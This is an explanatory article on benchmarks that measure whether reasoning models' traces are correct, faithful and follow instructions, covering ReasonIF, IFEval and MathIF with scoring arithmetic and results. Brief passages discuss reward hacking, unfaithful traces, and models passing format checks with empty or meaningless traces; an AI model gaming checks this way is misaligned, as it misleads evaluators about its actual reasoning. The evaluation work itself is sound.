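# Benchmarks for the reasoning quality and controllability of large reasoning models

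## What is being measured, and why a right answer is not enough

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it gives an answer. The answer can be right even when the working breaks an instruction. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was asked for the sum of 10 and 5 and told to use fewer than five words when reasoning. The model began its working with a twelve-word sentence restating the instruction, then kept reasoning before it correctly answered 15.

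A benchmark that checks only answers gives that output full marks. It deserves them if the user needed only the number, but a user who pays for the reasoning by length, or feeds it into a program that expects a certain format, has grounds for complaint.

A reasoning model's output has two parts. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text between the special markers that open and close the model's thinking. The final response is everything after it. A benchmark's code has to separate the two, because if an instruction bans commas only in the reasoning, a checker that searched the whole output would wrongly fail a model for a comma in its final response.

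### What the training rewards

DeepSeek-R1's training helps explain its behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, first describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule gives each of the model's outputs a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code against test cases. For format, the model had to put its reasoning between the right tags, but the content of that reasoning had no effect on the reward.

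The arithmetic shows how blunt this signal is. For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 outputs, and the training algorithm gave each output an "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes that output up or down:

advantage = (reward − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose all 16 outputs use the tags correctly, so the format reward cancels out, and 4 of them reach the right answer, worth one point each. The mean accuracy reward is then 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. That advantage applies to the whole output, including the trace, so a trace with sound steps gets the same 1.7 as one that made two mistakes but still reached the right answer.

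DeepSeek deliberately left the trace alone. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. They had also observed that learned reward models, including those that score individual steps, are open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task any better. Training this way raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer and were hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese.

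DeepSeek gave R1 itself more guidance. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. It also added a helpfulness reward based only on the final response and a harmlessness reward that covered the trace as well. None of these rewards graded the steps or depended on whether the trace followed a user's instructions. R1's results on ReasonIF are consistent with this training, since it followed every instruction about which language to reason in and none to reason entirely in capital letters, though a single match of this sort proves little.

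Other developers have trained models in a similar way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites Kimi K1.5, whose training also judged traces largely by the answers they led to. Both published recipes leave out existing methods that reward individual steps. Such training favours traces that help the model reach a right answer, but doesn't require them to be correct derivations of it. In the paper's experiments with small models on hard problems, traces that led to right answers were not always correct derivations. Other developers may reward more than these published recipes do.

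### Three properties, and how each fails alone

A correct answer does not show that the reasoning trace is sound or follows instructions, so a benchmark has to examine the trace itself, and its builder has to choose what to measure. Step correctness is whether each step is right, given the problem and the earlier steps. Compliance is whether the trace follows instructions about the reasoning, such as avoiding commas or staying in French. Control over the answer and the length of reasoning is whether the user can decide the form of the final response and how much reasoning comes before it.

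In an invented example, a user asks how many rolls are left after a bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 30. The user wants the reasoning to use no commas and at most 20 words, and the final response to be only a number.

| Reasoning trace | Final response | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times 8 is 96. 96 minus 30 is 66. | 66 | Nothing |
| 12 times 8 is 86. 86 minus 30 is 66. | 66 | Step correctness: both steps are wrong and the errors cancel |
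| 12 times 8 is 96, and 96 minus 30 is 66. | 66 | Compliance: the trace has a comma |
| 12 times 8 is 96. 96 minus 30 is 66. | There are 66 rolls left. | Control over the answer: the response is a sentence |
| 12 times 8 is 96. 96 minus 30 is 66. 66 plus 30 is 96. 96 divided by 8 is 12. | 66 | Control over length: the trace runs to 21 words |

The answer is 66 in every row, so a benchmark that extracts the number and compares it with the key gives every row the same score. Compliance and control overlap somewhat. A word limit in the prompt is a way to control length, but it is also an instruction about the reasoning, and ReasonIF treats it as one. Control over length also includes settings outside the prompt, such as the effort levels that developers let customers choose.

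### Valid traces and faithful traces

A trace is valid when its steps form a correct derivation of the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) divides validity into a local condition, that each step is correct under the rules of its domain, and a global condition, that the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. The paper distinguishes validity from faithfulness. A trace is faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer.

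The bakery problem can show the difference between validity and faithfulness. A model that had seen the problem in training might recall 66 and write the flawless first trace to fit it. That trace would be valid but unfaithful. If a model really did compute 86 and then made a second error, a trace showing those steps would be faithful even though the calculation was wrong.

Nobody can settle faithfulness by reading. Nwadike and colleagues propose an intervention instead: change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer moves. Put 97 in place of 96 in the bakery trace, let the model go on from there, and a model that depends on its trace should arrive at 67. If it still answers 66, the written steps are weak evidence about the computation underneath. (It might also have caught the error and put it right, which a careful test has to rule out.)

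One objection to testing traces is that they may be rationalisations after the fact. Nwadike and colleagues reply that researchers should measure and improve faithfulness rather than assume it, and that validity most directly supports claims about reasoning ability. This reply works well for benchmarks that check individual steps, because a step such as 12 × 8 = 86 is wrong whatever happened inside the model. It is weaker for anyone who reads a trace to learn why a model did something, because a valid but unfaithful trace can mislead them more than a plainly broken one. Puduppully and colleagues also note that an invalid trace does not rule out useful internal reasoning.

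### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. It is a property of the test, and is separate from whether a reasoning trace is valid. For example, a swimming pool might let children into the deep end if they pass a written quiz on strokes and safety rules. Two markers would agree on every quiz, and a child would probably get the same mark a week later, but the lifeguard would still know very little about who can swim.

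Nwadike and colleagues call answer accuracy an underdetermined proxy for reasoning, meaning that quite different processes can produce the same score. A model can answer some questions from memory. One question in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something, and a model that has seen "appeal to ignorance" defined can answer without working anything out. A model can also rely on word association. Asked where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, it can pick "populated areas" from the options because the words are closely associated. Even a problem that calls for several steps can stop testing reasoning if the model has seen enough similar ones. Nwadike and colleagues contrast a model that has seen three school-mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. For the second model,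 solving the next problem may be closer to completing a familiar pattern.

Similarly, a high compliance score does not by itself show that a model is controllable, meaning that its reasoning or answer changes as an instruction asks. A model that always reasons in English would pass every item that asks for English, even if it ignored the instruction. Showing that the instruction had an effect requires comparing the model's behavior with and without it.

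### Verifiable instructions

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark in which a program decides whether a model complied with its instructions. They argued that human grading is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that using a language model as the grader introduces errors of its own. Instructions like "write with a funny tone" are harder still to grade because the standard is unclear. IFEval therefore uses only verifiable instructions, which a short, deterministic program can check. It covers 25 types, including word counts, required keywords, output in JSON (a structured data format), all capitals and no commas, and has 541 prompts that each contain at least one such instruction.

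Instructions drawn at random can conflict, as when a prompt asks for five paragraphs but sets a limit of 20 words. And if every prompt words an instruction the same way, a good score may only reflect skill with that wording. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then checked and edited the prompts one by one.

The IFEval paper acknowledges that very few instructions are completely verifiable. Told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put the sentence in bold, and a plain text search then misses it because of the asterisks. IFEval therefore reports two scores. The strict score checks the response as written. The loose score checks eight versions of it, made by removing the bold and italic marks, the first line and the last line in every combination (including none), and counts a pass if any version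 passes. The loose score accepts the bold postscript, but it also passes some real failures, because a response over its word limit may fit once its first line is removed.

Scores also depend on whether a benchmark counts individual instructions or whole prompts. In November 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual instructions on the strict score, but it followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.8% and 43.1%. These figures are dated, but the distinction applies to any benchmark that puts several instructions in one prompt.

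IFEval checks whether a model's response follows instructions. Kwon and colleagues apply the same method to the reasoning trace, with instructions such as "When reasoning, refrain from the use of any commas", and all six of their instruction types closely resemble ones in IFEval. The method makes the measurement objective but somewhat weakens its construct validity. Hardly anyone cares about commas in a reasoning trace. Kwon and colleagues grant that the comma and capital-letter instructions are less realistic than the others, but include them as signs of general controllability. A compliance score alone cannot show whether a model that cannot avoid commas would also ignore an instruction that matters.

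### Who can see the trace

All of this requires the tester to have the reasoning trace. Kwon and colleagues tested six open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. They left out closed models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o-series on the grounds that, as of October 2025, the developers' APIs did not return reasoning traces. This was nearly right, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception. According to *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation at the time, that older model still returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, and customers who needed full reasoning from Claude 4 could ask the sales team.

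A year later the rules are stricter. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model. By default, the newer models return no readable thinking, only an encrypted copy that the customer passes back in later turns. Several of these models may also refuse to write their internal reasoning into the response when asked.

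OpenAI similarly hides the raw reasoning and offers a summary on request, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide from the period when GPT-5.5 was current. *AI Gateway OpenAI Reasoning*, September 2026 documentation from the hosting platform Vercel, still describes summaries. Google gives developers "thought summaries" for its Gemini models. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that each thought step in the Interactions API carries an encrypted signature and, optionally, a summary.

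A checker has to run on the reasoning trace itself, because the model that summarises the trace may add commas, leave out a wrong step or cut 3,000 words to 100. A score based on the summary would measure the summariser's work rather than the original reasoning.

Outsiders can still run some of these tests on closed models. They can test control over the answer on any model, because the final response is visible. OpenAI also reports how many reasoning tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes) each request used, so outsiders can check whether the length of the hidden reasoning responds to an instruction or a setting. To test step correctness or compliance inside the trace, they need an open model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw trace, which the company's hosted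 models withhold. For now, only the developers of Claude, Gemini and the hosted GPT models can check whether results from open models also hold for those models.

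## Writing instructions about the reasoning and checking compliance

A benchmark that tests compliance on an open model needs questions, instructions to attach to them, a prompt that joins the two, and a program that checks the trace. ReasonIF has all four and is small enough to follow from start to finish. Kwon and colleagues released it in October 2025 and published it in the Findings of ACL, a language-research conference, in July 2026.

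### From question to score

ReasonIF has 300 items, each pairing one question with one instruction. The questions come from five existing sets with known answers, so a tester can score accuracy and compliance on the same output.

| Question set | Content | Items |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 53 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, multiple choice | 59 |
| AMC | High-school mathematics contest | 54 |
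| AIME | Harder mathematics contest | 61 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 73 |

The instructions fall into six types, which Kwon and colleagues assigned to questions at random.

| Instruction type | What the trace must do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Use only the named language, one of seven | 52 |
| Word limit | Stay under a given number of words | 53 |
| Disclaimer | End with an exact phrase, such as "THIS ANALYSIS WAS CREATED BY AI" | 49 |
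| JSON | Put the reasoning in JSON format | 47 |
| Capitals | Use English and only capital letters | 43 |
| Commas | Contain no commas | 56 |

The prompt tells the model to think step by step, to put only its final answer inside answer tags, and to format its reasoning according to a rule. The rule follows in bold, and the question comes after it.

A checker reads the trace and returns 1 if it follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. For n items, the compliance score is the average:

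compliance score = (1/n) × Σ g(instruction, output)

Here g is the checker's result for one item. The same formula gives a score for a single instruction type or question set. The checker uses text matching for five of the types. Fixed rules can't reliably recognise a language, so Kwon and colleagues use a language-identification program for the language instruction. Such programs estimate the most likely language of a text, so a French trace with a few English sentences would probably pass, even though the instruction allows only French.

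Random pairing can also put an instruction on a question that it doesn't suit. An instruction to avoid commas is a problem if a geometry question needs coordinates. An instruction to write everything in capitals changes the units in a physics question, where "m" stands for metres and "M" for something else. Benchmark builders have to decide whether the checker should skip formulas. For checking language, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, tell the judge model that grades their Spanish traces to disregard formulas, code and proper nouns.

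### Aiming the same instruction at the trace and at the response

A low score in the trace could mean that the model can't follow the instruction anywhere. For example, it may be unable to write a paragraph without commas. To rule this out, Kwon and colleagues ran every item twice, applying the instruction once to the trace and once to the final response. If a model complies in the response but not in the trace, it can evidently follow the instruction, and its difficulty is specific to the trace.

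Kwon and colleagues' prompts for the two runs differ in more than the target, although the paper describes the target as the only difference. The response version tells the model to write out all its reasoning in the response, between tags labelled EXTERNALIZED, and to apply the rule there. The model therefore writes a second piece of reasoning, which the trace version does not require.

That second piece is probably easier to control. The model has usually already solved the problem in its trace, so it can give a short, tidy account. The tags also mark exactly which text the rule covers, whereas the trace version uses only the phrase "your reasoning", which a model could interpret as the explanation it is about to give the user.

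One of the tested models seems to have planned to follow its instruction in the wrong place. *Large Reasoning Models Fail to Follow Instructions During Reasoning* (2025), a post by Together AI, where most of the benchmark's creators work, shows a trace from GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's open models. The model was told to reason only in Spanish about the angle between two lines. It worked out 45 degrees in English, then ended its trace with "Let's produce Spanish reasoning then final answer." The trace is in English and rightly fails, but the model had not ignored the instruction, since it planned to write the Spanish reasoning after the trace.

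Kwon and colleagues anticipated some of this. They added a sentence to the trace version requiring the reasoning to go only between the thinking tags, reran it on GLM-4.5-Air and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and found no significant difference. This check did not include the GPT-OSS models, where the confusion appeared.

In a cleaner comparison, the tester would request both a trace and a written explanation in every run, name both in the prompt, and change only the words that say which one the rule covers. Scoring both texts each time would also catch a model that applies the rule to both. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its training procedure, in which a model that switches to reasoning in Chinese as instructed may also write its final answer in Chinese, although the answer was meant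 to stay in English.

### Results for six models of 2025

Kwon and colleagues tested two GPT-OSS models, GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Average compliance was 15.6% in the reasoning trace and 57.3% in the response. Qwen3-235B scored highest in both, at 25.0% and 78.7%.

Compliance varied widely around the averages, depending on the type of instruction. For language instructions, every model scored at least about 27%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100%. For JSON and capitals, every model scored zero in the trace, though GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its responses. (Together AI's post gives the best model a few percent in the trace on these two types.)

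The differences between the prompts may explain part of the gap, but they can hardly explain a fall from 75% to zero. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports a similar gap on a separate test suite, CoT-Control. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% in the trace and from 37.8% to 69.3% in the output, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The gap therefore seems real, but its exact size in ReasonIF is less certain because it depends partly on how the response prompt makes the task easier.

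### What a model that ignores instructions would score

The baseline for these results is above zero, because a model that ignores every instruction and always reasons in ordinary English, with commas, still passes the language items that request English. It fails the JSON, capitals, disclaimer and comma items. English was requested in 14 of the 52 language items, compared with the seven or so expected if the seven languages had been drawn evenly. Such a model would therefore score 26.9% on the language items, close to the lowest language score among the six models.

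The same model also passes some word-limit items. Kwon and colleagues set each limit at the 20th percentile of trace lengths without any instruction, which is the length that a fifth of such traces stay under. A model that ignores the limit should therefore pass about a fifth of the 53 items, or 10.6. Its overall score is then:

(14 + 10.6) / 300 = 8.2%

The average of 15.6% is thus only about 7 points above what a model could get by ignoring every instruction, and GPT-OSS-20B's 11% is less than 3 points above it. One way to allow for this is to rescale a score so that the baseline becomes 0 and full compliance stays at 100:

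adjusted score = 100 × (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

On this scale, Qwen3-235B's 25.0% becomes about 18%, and the average becomes 8%. The language items have a large influence here too. A model that followed every language instruction and ignored everything else would score (52 + 10.6) / 300, or 20.9%, not far below the best result in the study.

This arithmetic assumes that ordinary traces always contain commas, which short ones may not. It's better to measure the baseline directly by running the same questions without the instruction and checking whether the traces comply anyway. The response version needs its own baseline, which could be much higher. Its word limits come from the length of full traces, so a write-up of a solved problem may fit under them without any attempt to be brief.

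Van Deventer and colleagues measured baselines in this way, using instructions from ReasonIF and CoT-Control and scoring compliance from 0 to 1. GLM-5.2, a newer open model, scored 0.84 when told to avoid first-person words such as "I", but it scored 0.79 without the instruction. When told to begin every sentence with a given marker, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.00 without the instruction. Although the two instructed scores are similar, only the second is good evidence that the instruction changed the trace. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from a different developer, scored slightly lower when told to avoid a particular word (0.07) than without the instruction (0.10).

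### Whose traces set the word limit

The 10.6 word-limit passes in the baseline depend on which model's traces set the limit, and the ReasonIF paper gives two different accounts of this. In the main text, each model has its own limit for each question set. Under that rule, any model that ignores the limit scores 20%, a figure Kwon and colleagues present as an aid to interpreting the score. According to the appendix, however, the limits in the released benchmark come from GPT-OSS-120B, because it typically wrote the shortest traces of the six models.

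The two rules give the same limits for GPT-OSS-120B, but models that reason at greater length face a harder test. One item in Together AI's post sets an 860-word limit on a contest problem about palindromes. Suppose another model usually writes 3,000 words of reasoning on such problems and never fewer than 1,000. It would have to cut its usual reasoning by more than 70% to meet that limit, and it would pass none of these items by accident. If the same held for every question set, its baseline on the whole benchmark would fall from 8.2% to 14/300, or 4.7%. On the word-limit items, a score of zero from this model and 20% from GPT-OSS-120B could both mean that the instruction had no effect.

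Whether a model meets a word limit can depend more on the limit than on the model's ability to follow it. Yakovleva and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, before any extra training, met the word limit on none of ReasonIF's items but on 81% of items built from a different set of questions. The most likely explanation is that its usual reasoning traces on the second set were already short enough.

Setting a separate limit for each model also has a drawback, because models that write short traces get lower word limits than models that write long ones. A common limit is the right test for a user with a fixed budget, since exceeding it is equally bad whichever model does it. Separate limits suit a tester who wants to know whether the instruction shortens the trace at all.

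### ReasonIF on newer runs

ReasonIF results for 2026 models are scarce. Yakovleva and colleagues report one, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. They also report a result for Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model that was not among the original six. Both figures below were measured before the models received extra training.

| Instruction type | Expected if the model ignores instructions | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Qwen3-32B |
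|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 27% | 27% | 44% |
| Word limit | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| Commas | Near 0% | 4% | 26% |
| Disclaimer | 0% | 3% | 7% |
| JSON | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 8% | 8% | 13% |

Nemotron's overall score is what you would expect from a model that ignores instructions, and its language score matches the share of items that request English. Qwen3-32B does a little better. If it passed all 14 items that request English, its 44% language score means it also passed about 9 of the other 38.

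Yakovleva and colleagues used a different prompt, which puts the question first and the instruction after it in a marked block, so their scores can't safely be compared closely with those of October 2025. Still, a new group of testers, using a newer model and a clearly marked instruction, got the same scores of zero on JSON and capitals.

### Compliance on harder questions

Kwon and colleagues also asked whether models comply less on harder questions. For each model, they computed the correlation between accuracy and trace compliance across the five question sets. All six correlations were positive, averaging 0.784, so models tended to comply less on the sets where they got fewer answers right.

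Trace length could produce this pattern even if difficulty had no effect of its own. Harder questions tend to draw longer traces, which give the model more chances to break the instruction. If every sentence has the same independent 5% chance of containing a comma, a trace of 20 sentences avoids commas 36% of the time (0.95^20), while a trace of 100 sentences does so 0.6% of the time.

To account for this, Kwon and colleagues computed partial correlations. They removed the variation in accuracy and compliance that trace length predicts, then correlated what was left.

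| Model | Correlation | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.768 | 0.790 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.768 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.387 | 0.101 |

They conclude that the link holds for every model because all six values stay positive. That seems too strong for Qwen3-235B, which loses most of its correlation after the adjustment, and for DeepSeek-R1, which has almost none left. Each value is also based on only five points, one per question set, so none is precise.

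The question sets also differ in more than difficulty, since two are multiple-choice science and three are mathematics. The 300 items are spread over five sets and six instruction types, so each combination has about ten items, and random assignment won't have divided them evenly. Every model scored zero on the 90 JSON and capitals items, so a question set with more than its share of them would show lower compliance for that reason alone. To isolate difficulty, a benchmark builder could attach the same instructions to easy and hard questions from a single source.

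Harder problem sets affect compliance in the response as well as in the trace. Qwen3-235B's response score was 69.8 points above its trace score on GSM8K, but only 26.2 points above it on the harder AIME. Since trace compliance tended to fall on harder sets, response compliance must have fallen faster for the gap to narrow.

### Choosing the instructions

Kwon and colleagues chose four of their six instruction types with users' needs in mind. A reader who isn't fluent in English may want the reasoning in another language, a customer may want to cap its cost, an engineer may want JSON to feed into a program, and some users may want a warning at the end. The other two types, which ban commas and lower-case letters, only test how well the reasoning can be controlled.

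Somebody would notice if a model failed to follow a useful instruction, but models often do what these instructions require anyway, such as reasoning in English. Arbitrary instructions rarely match a model's default behavior. For example, hardly any model writes entirely in capitals unprompted, so each pass is good evidence that the instruction had an effect. A benchmark that includes both kinds should report their results separately, because an average of the two has no clear meaning for a user or a researcher.

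All six types also concern the surface of the text. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that a user might more plausibly want a trace to, for example, spell out the intermediate steps, avoid a known shortcut, or check the work before answering. They wrote three new instructions closer to these aims. One requires a draft answer between tags, another four labelled sections that include a verification, and the third a comparison of two approaches before choosing one. Untrained Qwen3-32B followed them 2% of the time.

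To check an instruction to try two approaches, a program can look for the headings "Approach 1" and "Approach 2", but it can't determine whether the second approach is a real alternative or the first one reworded. In general, a simple program can verify less of an instruction as the instruction gets closer to the substance of the reasoning.

New instructions also help test how far a score generalises. After one kind of training on ReasonIF's six instruction types, Qwen3-32B reached 97% on the benchmark but only 34% on the three new instructions. Once developers train on a benchmark's instruction types, a high score is weak evidence that a model will follow other instructions. Benchmark builders can guard against this by keeping some types private.

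ReasonIF uses one instruction per item, and Kwon and colleagues list this among its limitations, since real users often give several at once. Combining the existing types would be awkward, however. Of the 15 possible pairs, at least 4 clash:

- JSON separates its fields with commas, so it conflicts with the comma ban for anything longer than a single field.
- The disclaimer must be the last thing in the trace, but a JSON object ends with a closing bracket.
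- The disclaimers are in English, so they break an instruction to use only Spanish.
- The capitals instruction itself requires English, and Arabic, Chinese and Hindi have no capital letters.

Other pairs are possible but would need better checkers. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would badly undercount the words in a Chinese trace. Chinese and Arabic also have their own comma characters, which a search for the ordinary comma would miss.

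Beginning with single instructions also makes it easier to distinguish between models. If a model follows each of three instructions 15% of the time, and its successes are independent, it follows all three about 0.3% of the time. Nearly every model would score zero on such a combination. Combined instructions become informative once models do well on single ones.

### Strict and partial scores

ReasonIF gives no partial credit. If the instruction is to avoid commas, a 2,000-word trace with one comma scores zero, the same as a trace with a hundred. IFEval's loose score, described earlier, disregards formatting around a compliant text but also gives no partial credit. Van Deventer and colleagues give partial credit for six of their eight instructions.

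| Instruction | Score for one trace |
|---|---|
| Use only capitals | Share of letters that are capitals |
| Begin each sentence with a marker | Share of sentences that do |
| End each sentence with a marker | Share of sentences that do |
| Number the sentences | Numbers found in the right order, divided by that count or the number of sentences, whichever is larger |
| Replace certain letters with digits | Share of replaceable letters that the model replaced |
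| Reason in Spanish | Share of the prose in Spanish, as estimated by a judge model |
| Avoid a given word | 1 if the word is absent, otherwise 0 |
| Avoid first-person words | 1 if they are all absent, otherwise 0 |

Partial scoring can show an effect that strict scoring misses. Under an instruction to write in capitals, a trace with no extra capitals and a trace with a single lower-case word would both get a strict score of zero. Van Deventer and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's share of capital letters was 0.03 both with and without the instruction, which reflects the capitals in ordinary English, so strict scoring would miss no effect for that model. For GLM-5.2, the instruction raised the share from 0.04 to 0.61.

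An average of partial scores is harder to interpret, though. A mean of 0.61 could come from a model that complies fully in 61% of its traces and ignores the instruction in most of the others, or from one that writes 61% of every trace in capitals and never fully complies. Reporting the strict score alongside the partial one lets readers tell these cases apart.

Averaging scores across the two kinds of rule is also misleading. In a trace of 200 sentences, one missing marker gives a score of 0.995, while one "I" gives zero. One instruction can therefore look much harder than another only because its rule gives no partial credit.

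Van Deventer and colleagues report the eight scores separately for twelve open models, using 30 questions per instruction. A selection of these scores shows how much an overall average would hide.

| Model | Capitals | Spanish | Avoid a word | Avoid first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
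| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The later Qwen models are far better than Qwen3-32B at capitals and Spanish, but worse at leaving a word out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is worse than DeepSeek-V3.2 at capitals and Spanish, but better at leaving a word out. Newer models are therefore not consistently more compliant than older ones. ReasonIF found that models failed at capitals across the board, but this may no longer be true of all open models. These scores are partial and come mostly from easy questions, so they don't show how the same models would score on ReasonIF.

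GLM-5.2 scores 0.23 for capitals here but scored 0.61 in the experiment mentioned above, although both experiments included the instruction. Such a large difference within one paper is a good reason to measure the baseline and the instructed score in the same run.

Whether to use strict or partial scoring should depend on how the trace will be used. Strict scoring suits a trace that must be valid JSON, because a program may reject the whole trace over one missing bracket. It also suits a ban on a confidential name, because a single appearance is a leak. Partial scoring is more appropriate when a trace must be in Spanish, because someone who reads Spanish and little English still benefits if 90% of it is.

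### Traces that comply but contain no reasoning

A model could pass most of ReasonIF's instruction types without any reasoning in its trace, unless the checkers guard against this. An empty trace contains no commas and stays under any word limit, a trace containing only the required disclaimer meets the instruction to end with it, and a pair of curly brackets is valid JSON.

Training can push a model in this direction. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a version of Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small reasoning model, trained with its reasoning switched off. Its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose to 45.37%, but the researchers read its outputs and found that it had overfitted to format constraints, disregarded other instructions and produced meaningless fragments instead of full sentences. The test scored responses rather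 than reasoning traces, but a program that checks only the format of a trace has the same weakness.

When Yakovleva and colleagues trained models on word limits, they guarded against near-empty traces by making the model continue reasoning if it had used less than a fifth of the words allowed. A benchmark could similarly fail any trace below a minimum length. The minimum has to depend on the question, because a fixed one would penalize suitably brief traces. The bakery problem in the previous section, for example, needs only about ten words of working.

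A trace can also meet a minimum length while performing its steps only superficially. In another experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to follow a procedure in its trace: draft a response, review the draft against the user's requirements, and revise it if the review finds a fault. When tested on IFEval, the model followed the procedure in 92% of its responses. Yet of 631 first drafts that broke a requirement, it flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it repaired about 70 drafts. Checking only for the draft and review sections would have shown high compliance, even though most of the faulty drafts were never repaired.

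Reporting answer accuracy and trace length alongside the compliance score can expose some of these cases. If accuracy falls sharply when the instruction is present, the model may be reasoning less well in order to comply. Accuracy is a weak check on easy questions, because a model can add 10 and 5 without a trace. If a model answers a hard AIME problem correctly with an almost empty trace, the tester should look at the final response, since the model may have done its reasoning there, where the checker doesn't look.

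## Testing control over the answer and over the length of the reasoning

Most users read the final answer and seldom look at the reasoning trace, so instructions about the answer probably matter to more people than instructions about the reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of mathematics problems with instructions about the answer attached. The paper came out in May 2025 and was published at the ACL conference in July 2026. Fu and colleagues use the benchmark to argue that training a model to reason better makes it worse at following instructions.

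### Constraints on a mathematics answer

MathIF calls its instructions constraints. A program can check all 15 of them, which fall into four categories.

| Category | Constraints | What they ask of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | Contain at least, around or at most a given number of words |
| Lexical | 4 | Use only one language; include, avoid or repeat certain words |
| Format | 7 | For example, use exactly three bullet points, only capitals, or no commas |
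| Affix | 3 | End with an exact phrase, sit inside quotation marks, or begin by repeating the request |

Unlike ReasonIF, MathIF also combines constraints. Fu and colleagues listed the possible pairs and triples, removed those that conflicted or overlapped, and drew 30 pairs and 15 triples at random from the rest. The benchmark has 420 problems from five existing sets, divided equally among problems with one, two and three constraints.

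Each answer gets two scores, much like IFEval's scores for whole prompts and for individual instructions. Hard accuracy is 1 if the answer meets all the constraints and 0 otherwise, while soft accuracy is the share of constraints it meets.

Fu and colleagues tested 23 open models. Qwen3-14B did best, with a hard accuracy of 50.7%, ahead of the larger Qwen3-32B (43.8%) and a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (41.4%). Averaging the published scores of all 23 models gives these figures:

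| Constraints per problem | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 42% | 42% |
| Two | 23% | 47% |
| Three | 17% | 51% |

The fall in hard accuracy is unsurprising, but the rise in soft accuracy is odd. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra constraints may help a model follow each one, though the triples may instead have contained easier constraints. Qwen3-14B met all its constraints on 47.9% of the problems with triples but only 40.7% of those with pairs, and two other Qwen3 models show the same reversal. With so few combinations, chance differences in which constraints were combined can affect the scores. Testing each triple, and the pairs and single constraints inside it, on the same problems would avoid this.

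Compliance also fell on harder problems. Average hard accuracy was 39% on GSM8K's school arithmetic, 32% on Minerva's university-level problems, 25% on MATH-500, 20% on olympiad problems and 17% on AIME. Qwen3-32B dropped from 73% on GSM8K to 18% on AIME. A few models didn't drop, such as OlympicCoder-32B, which scored 37% on GSM8K and 38% on AIME.

### The evidence for a trade-off

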